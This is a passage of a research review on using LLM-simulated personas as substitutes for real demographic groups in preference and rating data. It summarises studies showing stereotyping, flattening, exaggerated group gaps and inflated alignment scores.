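When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model shown first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one shown last 7.2% of the time. People only slightly preferred the last position. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so each model appeared first about equally often and the bias cancelled out in the overall ranking. But the order could easily decide the result for any one participant.

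A simulation can also get the average right by sharing a preference that most people have. GPT-4o favoured longer answers about as much as people did. The two tuned models wrote the longest answers and the prompted model the shortest, so that preference alone would put the models in roughly the right order without any information about the participants.

Group results fall between these two levels, and neither a correct average nor a high individual score shows that they are right. Suppose half of all users are older and choose answer A 50% of the time, and the other half are younger and choose it 70% of the time. Several simulators could give the correct overall figure of 60%:

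| | Older users choosing A | Younger users choosing A | Everyone | Matches with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 70% | 60% | |
| Faithful simulator | 50% | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| Simulator that ignores age | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Simulator that exaggerates age | 30% | 90% | 60% | 58% |
| Simulator that reverses the groups | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The figures in the last column apply if each simulator has no information about a person except their age group. The simulator that exaggerates the gap matches more individuals than the one that reproduces it correctly because, for younger users, it chooses their most common answer more often. So even good individual accuracy wouldn't show that a simulated gap between groups is the right size, and researchers have to compare the simulated gap with the real one.

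Kirk and colleagues report the simulation's accuracy by type of conversation, but not by age, gender or ethnicity. They have released the paired human and simulated data, so others can calculate accuracy for these groups. But only 44 of the returning participants are 65 or older, and only 50 are Black. The oldest group gave about 150 rankings, so the difference in accuracy between that group and everyone else would have a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points.

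The conversations are another reason to doubt simulated groups. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration to the UK and Israel–Palestine, while simulated ones avoided these subjects in favour of general debates about remote work or universal basic income. The simulated participants also resembled each other far more than the real ones did. A simulation in which everyone raises the same few subjects would miss any unequal benefit that arises because groups ask about different things. Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening message didn't help, and it still named the right favourite only about 32% of the time.

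This test used simple persona prompting with GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Models trained specifically to imitate users may also do better.

### Does a profile bring a model closer to the group?

Occhipinti and colleagues tested groups directly, using ratings instead of choices between answers. They used three DEMO tasks, in which people rated how offensive a Reddit comment is, how polite an email is and how intimate a tweet is. The data contain 43,402 ratings by 971 people. They asked 23 open models for a rating on the same five-point scale and recorded the probability each model gave to every point. They compared these probabilities with the spread of each group's real ratings, using the similarity score based on the earth mover's distance.

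When the models were given no profile, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the average similarity was 0.047 higher for white raters than for Black raters. That gap is like moving an extra 19% of the simulated ratings by one point to match Black raters. The models matched men and women about equally well.

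Occhipinti and colleagues then added a line such as "you are White" to the prompt. On average, the instruction-tuned models matched people's ratings almost exactly as well as they did without the line, but the effect varied by group. Similarity rose slightly for white raters, men and people with a college degree or only a high-school education. It fell for Asian raters, women, people with a graduate degree and, most of all, Black raters, by 0.033.

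Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for Asian raters, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. On the politeness task, none of the minority profiles did worse than giving the model no profile. Four women had rated one Reddit comment 1, 1, 3 and 5. When Llama 70B was told that it was a woman, it put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating for that comment.

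The researchers also tested 11 of the models in their base form, before instruction tuning. Adding a profile improved the match for ten of the 11 and, averaged across the base models, for every group. This suggests that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect, although the comparison can't identify which part of the tuning is responsible. Base models still aren't better simulators. Without a profile, they scored 0.077 lower than the instruction-tuned models, and adding one raised their score by only 0.014. Larger models matched people better in general, but they didn't benefit more from a profile.

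The loss for Black raters is more robust than the gains for majority groups. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its race or age, the effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups tested. The loss for Black raters also remained when the researchers accounted for chance variation in who rated each text.

However, each text has only about six ratings on average, and many have only one from a Black or an Asian rater. Hispanic and non-binary raters were too few to include. The raters also judged how offensive a comment was rather than choosing between two chatbot answers, so the results can't show how a persona would choose in a preference pair. They are still a good reason to test a profile against ratings from the group it stands for before using it.

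### Are simulated gaps the right size?

A poor match with a group doesn't necessarily mean a wrong gap between groups, because a model might be equally wrong about both. Occhipinti and colleagues report how far each group's average rating lies from everyone's, and how far each profile moves the instruction-tuned models' average. Subtracting one group's figures from another's gives the real and simulated gaps, in points on the five-point scale:

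| Task | Groups | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus white | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus white | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | Black minus white | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Politeness | Asian minus white | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Intimacy | Black minus white | 0.17 | 0.19 |
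| Intimacy | Asian minus white | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | 0.12 | 0.06 |

These figures are approximate, because the groups didn't all rate the same texts. Some of the simulated gaps are about right, such as the one between Black and white raters on intimacy. On offensiveness, the models exaggerated the gap between Black and white raters by half and showed one between women and men that didn't exist in the human ratings. Two of the six racial gaps are reversed. Someone with only the simulated ratings couldn't tell which gaps are accurate.

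Synthetic personas have similar problems when they answer opinion surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, but 60–69% among simulated respondents. Real conservatives and liberals disagree within each group much more than simulated ones do.

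*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the groups that disagree most in reality also disagree most when a model plays them. Across opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, the correlation between real and simulated group differences was weak or negative. For GPT-4o on websites it was −0.37, so pairs of groups with larger real differences tended to have smaller simulated ones. A model can exaggerate differences between groups overall and still put the largest gaps between the wrong groups.

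### Estimating a group's view instead of playing a member

Some of the best evidence for using models comes from asking them to estimate how a group would answer, rather than to answer as one of its members. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. It compared the estimates for 120 comments with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. A model's estimate was also more accurate than one person's guess about a group, even when that person belonged to it.

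This is useful if the alternative is to ask one or two people, but three to five people give only a rough estimate. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, the percentage in a random sample will typically be off by about 26 percentage points with three women and 20 with five. An error that size is tolerable for sorting comments into "most women would object" and "few would", but too large for measuring a gap of a few points between women and men. Asking the model again helps little, because it gives nearly the same estimate each time. Asking 50 women reduces the typical error to about 6 points.

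Amin and colleagues also separated general skill at judging comments from sensitivity to what distinguishes a group, and people were still better than models at the latter. A model can therefore estimate each group's average fairly well, mostly by recognising what everyone finds toxic, and still be poor at telling the groups apart.

### Adding simulated ratings to real ones

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Xu, Derricks and colleagues used language models to generate extra training data for groups with few real raters. They gave the models a rater's demographic profile and asked for a short explanation and a rating. Their main model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks and uses a rater's demographics to help decide which of them predict that person's rating.

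These ratings were checked against real ones on five tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall, the correlation was 0.50 for politeness, 0.47 for offensiveness and 0.41 for toxicity, but only 0.23 for doctors' communication with patients and 0.20 for chatbot safety. This agreement is moderate, and better than chance on every task. The errors were generally no larger for minority groups than for majority ones, with a few exceptions.

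Much of that agreement may have nothing to do with the profiles. Most people find the same emails rude, so a model that did not use the profile would also produce ratings that correlate with people's ratings. A run without profiles would have shown how much the demographics added, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. They did compare the models with a rule that always predicts the average rating. Llama's typical error was smaller than this rule's on three tasks, but larger on politeness and doctors' communication.

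Adding simulated ratings to the training data made the DEM-MoE model better at predicting real ratings of offensiveness and safety. It didn't help with ratings of doctors' communication, which depend heavily on personal experience. Randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to represent different demographic viewpoints, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from having more examples. These results support using simulated ratings as extra training data where a test on real ratings shows a benefit.

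### Building personas from real records

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built "digital twins", simulated copies of real people based on a large amount of information about each one. The twins were barely more accurate than copies based only on the person's demographics. According to the summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), accuracy averaged 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of the accuracy above chance therefore came from predicting how people in general respond, so an accuracy of 75% is weak evidence that a simulation captures how a particular person differs from others.

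Survey histories seem to help personas match groups more than individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from a Dutch survey panel's earlier answers and tested them on the same people's later answers. The personas came closer to the overall spread of answers but were still of limited use for predicting an individual's answers.

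Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, examined which records are worth using. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read a person's film reviews, shopping history or survey answers, wrote a persona and guessed the person's demographics. For each group, 30 matching personas gave a probability for each answer to a new question, and the researchers averaged them. They measured the error with the total variation distance:

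$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|U(x) - S(x)\right|$$

Here $U(x)$ is the share of the real group that chose answer $x$, and $S(x)$ is the share of the simulated group that did. A distance of 0.15 means that 15% of the simulated answers would have to change for the two sets of shares to match.

Personas built from film reviews, shopping histories or a different survey rarely matched people's answers better than a one-line prompt such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, the distance from people's answers (lower is better) was 0.151 for the one-line prompt, 0.163 for personas from shopping histories and 0.169 for personas from film reviews. This was partly because Claude often guessed people's demographics wrongly, which put personas in the wrong groups. Sorting the personas by people's self-reported labels consistently reduced the error.

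On average, the one-line prompt naming the group was hardly better than telling Claude only that the person was from the United States. Naming the group reduced the distance by 0.009 on two of the five surveys, made no difference on a third, and increased it by 0.005 and 0.009 on the other two.

Personas worked best when they were built from the same survey the researchers wanted to predict. Lee and colleagues gave Claude people's real demographics and their answers to 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, then tested the personas on the rest. Across three splits of the questions, the distances were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the one-line prompt. The improvement was only 0.8 to 2 percentage points, but it appeared in every split and was largest for small groups, where better estimates are most needed.

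These tests cover only US surveys and groups with one attribute, such as women or people over 65. They measure the error within each group, not the gap between groups. A researcher who has already surveyed several hundred older people could use such personas for a first estimate of their answers to a few new questions. The personas are much less useful for a group that nobody has surveyed.

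## How do persona labels bring in stereotypes?

When a language model is prompted to answer as an older Black woman, its answer depends on how those words were used in its training text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, identify three problems: people outside a group write much of the text that names it, training favours the most likely answer, and a prompt that mentions only an identity implies that the identity explains the answer.

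### What a model learns from a group's name

Training text rarely records who wrote it. A 71-year-old woman who reviews a phone online usually doesn't mention her age, so a model can't connect her opinion with her age. Suppose older women write 1,000 posts about phones and mention their age in 50 of them, while other people write 200 posts about older women and their phones. Other people wrote 80% of the 250 posts that link older women to phones. A model playing an older woman may therefore reproduce mostly what those other people think, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

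Researchers suspect that persona labels bring in stereotypes about groups whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, seldom bring up their own race. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision do discuss their identities, but many outsiders discuss those identities too.

Flattening is a loss of variety within a group. Wang and colleagues attribute it to cross-entropy, the loss that models minimise when they learn to predict text:

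$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often answer $a$ appears in the training text, and $q(a)$ is the probability the model gives it. This explanation is incomplete, because the loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. If 70% of a group's answers are "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93. Training on cross-entropy alone therefore pushes the model towards the group's real spread of answers.

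Preference tuning can remove that spread, because DPO can turn a modest majority preference into an almost certain answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that tuning made the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 especially flat. But they also found flattening in a model tuned on data without moralising answers, so tuning for good behaviour can't be the only cause.

The third problem is essentialising, which means treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines what someone thinks. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it replied that it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. Such a person's view of immigration may have nothing to do with their eyesight, but the prompt included no other information about them.

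### Comparing models with members and outsiders

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their written answers with those of four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as if they belonged to a group they weren't in. For each question, the researchers collected about 100 answers per identity from each source.

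After words naming the identity were removed, six measures tested whether a model's answers were closer to those of group members or outsiders. One measure turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the member's answer and the outsider's answer closest to each of the model's.

One question asked what life is like for a member of the group in America. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two questions about politics gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for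 white people.

These counts are less conclusive than they look, because the six measures all use the same answers. Some of the similarity between the models and the outsiders may also come from the task, since both were performing an identity while members were just answering a question. No persona combined race with age, so we can't tell from the study how well a model would portray an older Black woman.

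The researchers found no misportrayal in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic. They explain that identity made little difference to the answers in those tasks, which also left little for the test to detect. Picking one of two ready-made answers for a preference dataset is also a constrained task. In *PERSONA* and the 10th Village, however, a model also writes the preferred answer, which leaves much more room for stereotypes.

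Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted each answer into one of five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. The models' answers about being non-binary often included complaints that people ignore their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. One participant said they use both "he" and "they".

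### Have newer models solved the problem?

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with members and outsiders on models from 2025 or 2026. Other tests of newer models still find exaggerated differences between groups and too little variety within them.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the demographics and politics of real survey respondents. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while the spread of answers within each party was 41% to 91% of the real spread. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, differed most from the real respondents on both measures. But it answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The groups were political parties, so the figures may not apply to age, sex or race.

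*When Synthetic Users Fail* says that models exaggerate groups rather than flatten them, using "flatten" to mean erasing differences between groups. A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and also show too little variety within them. Suppose group membership explains 10% of the variation in people's answers. If a simulation doubles the distance between the groups' averages and halves the standard deviation within each group, membership explains 64% of the variation in the simulated answers.

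Some of the simulated differences between groups were almost entirely invented. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but the simulated difference was 74 points. Larger models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated the importance of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

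The most recent evidence on race comes from AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They told four small models to react to news headlines as one of 12 personas, such as a 60-year-old Black woman. Each model rated the persona's mood, anger, fear and similar reactions. There were 84 statistically significant differences between Black and white personas, and the Black persona had the more negative reaction in 82 of them.

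Only 42 of the 600 headlines concerned race, immigration or policing, and the gap was about as large on the rest, where the typical odds ratio was 0.59. At that ratio, if half of a white persona's reactions were neutral or better, about 37% of a Black persona's would be. This suggests that the models associate Black people with negative feelings in general, rather than with concern about particular news. But the researchers didn't ask people to react to the same headlines, so the study can't show how far the simulated reactions differ from real ones. Age had no consistent effect.

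### How a stereotype passes the whole test

A stereotype can enter when a model invents a persona, before the persona has made any choices. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent personas to fit the results of personality questionnaires. When the researchers set psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility, to its maximum, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ personas. In a preference dataset built this way, a gap between non-binary personas and others could partly reflect differences in hostility. Sampling the demographics from census records avoids this, but only for the attributes the census covers.

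The choice itself is the next place where a stereotype can enter. Here is an invented record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Persona | Black woman, aged 71 |
| Prompt | How do I keep the photos on my phone safe? |
| Answer A | Gives the steps for turning on automatic backup |
| Answer B | Calls her "sis" and suggests asking a grandchild |
| Chosen answer | B |

Suppose 75% of real older Black women would choose A, but the model playing them chooses B 90% of the time. A developer tunes another model on many records like this one. Before tuning, it gave answers like A and B equally often, and afterwards it gives answers like B 95% of the time. An LLM judge with the same stereotype then scores how often the model gives the answer an older Black woman would prefer:

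| Who decides which answer is preferred | Before tuning | After tuning | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge playing the persona | 50% | 86% | 36 points |
| Real older Black women | 50% | 27.5% | −22.5 points |

The developer reports a large gain for "older Black women", although the model now serves them worse. Nothing in the training process reveals this, and neither does testing on held-out records, because they contain the same stereotype. Asking other people to play the persona, as in the check on *PERSONA*, may not help if they share the stereotype. A judge from another company would reveal the error only if it had learned something different about the group.

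A developer could catch the error before tuning by asking 20 real older Black women to choose between A and B. About 18 would choose B if the simulation were right, but only about five would with the preferences assumed here. A sample this small can reveal an error this large, although the developer would need to check more than one prompt. The 10th Village had no such check. The same model family supplied the preferences, learned them and judged the result.

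Real raters could also compare the tuned and untuned models' answers. This check is useful even when the original records are accurate, because tuning can apply a preference in situations where it doesn't belong. A woman who likes a friendly greeting when she asks about photos may not want one when she asks about a cancer diagnosis.

### How flattening inflates a score

A stereotype can inflate a model's score even when the stereotype matches the group's most common preference. Suppose older women and younger men both split 60–40 on every question. The best single answer for each group satisfies 60% of its members, which is the agreement ceiling. If a simulator assigns the majority preference to 95% of older women but only 75% of younger men, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 95% for older women and 75% for younger men. The simulator creates the entire 20-point gap, and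 it makes the model appear to serve older women almost perfectly when the model's answers would satisfy only 60% of them.

Models portray some groups with less variety than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) had five open models write self-descriptions for personas from 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Descriptions of non-binary personas varied least in meaning, while those of men were among the most varied. Descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also more alike than those of other groups. The results cover self-descriptions rather than preferences, so they don't show how much a score would change.

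Comparing simulated answers with real people's choices can reveal an inflated score. If a method gives everyone in a group the same answer, the amount of agreement among real members limits how well it can score. If it scores above that limit with simulated members on the same questions, they must agree with each other too much. A score below the limit doesn't rule this out, since too much agreement can also raise a poor method's score without lifting it past the limit.

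### What happens when the data are used for training

Stereotyped records do more damage as training data than as test data, because they change the answers people receive. If the training prompts include a user's demographics, the model can learn to tell older Black women to ask a grandchild for help. A company might then give the model those details about real users, or the model might infer them from a name or writing style. If the training prompts don't include demographics, the model can't learn to treat the group differently, but such records may make its answers less useful for everyone.

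Training on exaggerated differences can also make a model treat groups differently in ways their members never asked for. In the education example, simulated people with different levels of education disagreed sharply about government, while real people's views overlapped almost completely. A model tuned to match the simulation would give these groups opposite answers.

Flattening most harms people who differ from the rest of their group. If 40% of a group prefers B but only 5% of its simulated members do, most of the evidence of that preference is lost before training starts. Training on pooled data can then further reduce the minority's influence. Adding more simulated personas from the same model won't restore the missing preferences.

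Wang and colleagues also object to using a model to speak for people whom others have often spoken over. They give the example of autistic people who wanted accommodations and less stigma, while carers and relatives argued for medical treatment. Someone could likewise use a simulated preference as a reason not to ask people what they want. This objection would remain even if simulations became accurate, because people may want a say in a decision as well as the right outcome.

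### Names, interviews and randomness

Replacing a label with a name might help, because people's names often appear next to what they wrote. Wang and colleagues, for example, told models to speak as Darnell Pierre instead of as a Black man. For Black men and women, names often brought the answers closer to what members of the group had written, though a gap remained. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers as Black men, and names helped less for white personas.

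Names don't always convey the identity a researcher intends. Lutz and colleagues used titles and surnames, and some models given a surname common among Black Americans produced a persona of a Frenchman living in Paris. Few names reliably indicate that someone is 71, so replacing labels with names is less useful for age.

Lutz and colleagues also tested an interview format, in which the prompt contains a question about the persona's gender or race and the persona's reply. To measure stereotyping, they counted words that were significantly more common for one group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Names and interviews both produced fewer of these words than direct labels did in all five models.

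Fewer such words don't necessarily mean a more accurate persona, because a model that ignored the label would produce none. Lutz and colleagues therefore compared the models' answers with real survey responses from OpinionQA. For the best model, the interview format with an explicit label reduced the average distance between its answers and people's answers from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers would score 0.25. Names made no clear difference, even in the interview format. Two of the five models did worse than random answers.

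The interview format also had mixed effects on another stereotype. When instructed directly, in English, to think of a Hispanic persona, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in another language, but it wrote none that way in the interview format. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was higher with an interview (13%) than with a direct instruction (8%). An interview may therefore work better than a bare label with some models and worse with others, so researchers need to test it on the model they use.

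Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness when a model generates text, makes less likely words more common:

$$q_T(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1/T}}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the probability of option $a$ at the normal temperature of 1, and $T$ is the new temperature. Suppose a simulated group splits 95–5 and the real group splits 60–40. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changes the simulated split only to 89–11, and matching the real split would take a temperature of about 7.3. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote nonsense at 1.4, and that its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

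A model that only has to output "A" or "B" can use a much higher temperature without producing nonsense. But if the simulated group prefers the wrong answer, a higher temperature can only move the split closer to 50–50, not make the right answer more popular.

Random variation also differs from lasting disagreement between people. Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with survey participants who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The participants switched sides on an issue 8% of the time. One model's simulated people switched 15–18% of the time when it was given a higher temperature, life stories or instructions to be diverse. A group of such personas can show a realistic spread of answers even if no member has a stable preference, so a method that tries to learn individual tastes from them would learn partly from noise.

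### Adding more than demographics

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona individual traits that stayed the same from question to question. They randomly assigned a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and issues on which the persona was more liberal or conservative than its party. They then adjusted the answers to match published survey totals and made each persona more consistent.

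Among methods compared at the same level of consistency, this method came closest to the real pattern of which opinions go together, on all three surveys and with both open models. In one test its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real people. Adding unrelated details such as hobbies helped much less, so a longer profile isn't enough. The method has been tested only on US politics, though, and applying it to choices between chatbot answers would require working out which lasting differences matter for those choices.

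Personas can also get their detail from real records. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used people's posts on Bluesky, a social network, to write first-person life stories for 3,000 personas. An LLM judge found contradictions in 18% of these stories, compared with 63% of stories that a model had invented. On one survey, the distance between the personas' answers and real people's answers was 0.43 with invented stories and 0.38 with SYNTHIA's. On the other survey, it was 0.35 with both. The distance between two samples of real people was only 0.06 to 0.08.

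The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups also shrank in four of five demographic categories, falling from 0.22 to 0.17 for gender. But a model predicted each persona's demographics from its story, so stereotypes could still affect who was counted as a woman or an older person. Even when a story drew on more than 200 posts, about a quarter of its claims were not supported by those posts.

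Much longer records help a model tell people apart, but only slightly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between the simulated and real answers to new questions was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model knew only demographics.

Researchers who only want a wider range of answers can leave demographics out of their personas. Wang and colleagues asked models to brainstorm the harms of an imaginary app, among other tasks, and compared demographic personas with ones defined by personality type, politics, star sign or random facts about their lives. Sensitive demographic labels weren't necessary for any model to reach its widest range of answers. Star signs also worked, which shows that varied answers needn't represent anyone. Leaving demographics out isn't an option when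 the groups themselves matter, as in a test of whether older Black women benefit from alignment, which has to include age, race and sex.

### When synthetic personas are worth using

Synthetic personas still have advantages. They can answer thousands of questions cheaply without getting tired or dropping out, and developers can repeat a test whenever they change a model. Using invented profiles also avoids storing a real person's age, race and private conversations together. Profiles built from real records lose some of this protection. Rahimzadeh and colleagues removed names and contact details from the posts, but they also released data on which of the people behind the personas follow each other, which might help someone identify them.

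Pilot studies are a good use of personas, because real people later check the result. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), models simulate participants from different demographic groups answering a draft questionnaire, and researchers read the models' reasoning to see whether the groups would understand each question as intended. If a simulation wrongly flags a question as unclear, the researchers lose only the little time it takes to rewrite it. Personas can also help researchers find prompts on which groups might disagree, and so make better use of a limited budget for real raters. Researchers should add some prompts at random, since a simulator will miss disagreements it has not learned about.

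Wang and colleagues also accept that personas may be justified when a study would otherwise be too expensive, or when the material could distress participants. They consider constrained annotation tasks less risky than questions about what it's like to belong to a group, partly because they found no misportrayal in the annotation tasks.

The most upsetting conversations, such as the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", can be the ones where a group's own judgement matters most, which makes it hard to spare people from reading them. A model could sort thousands of such conversations first, so that fewer people have to read them. Black raters who had agreed to see this kind of material could then judge a small sample, including some that the model had passed as safe.
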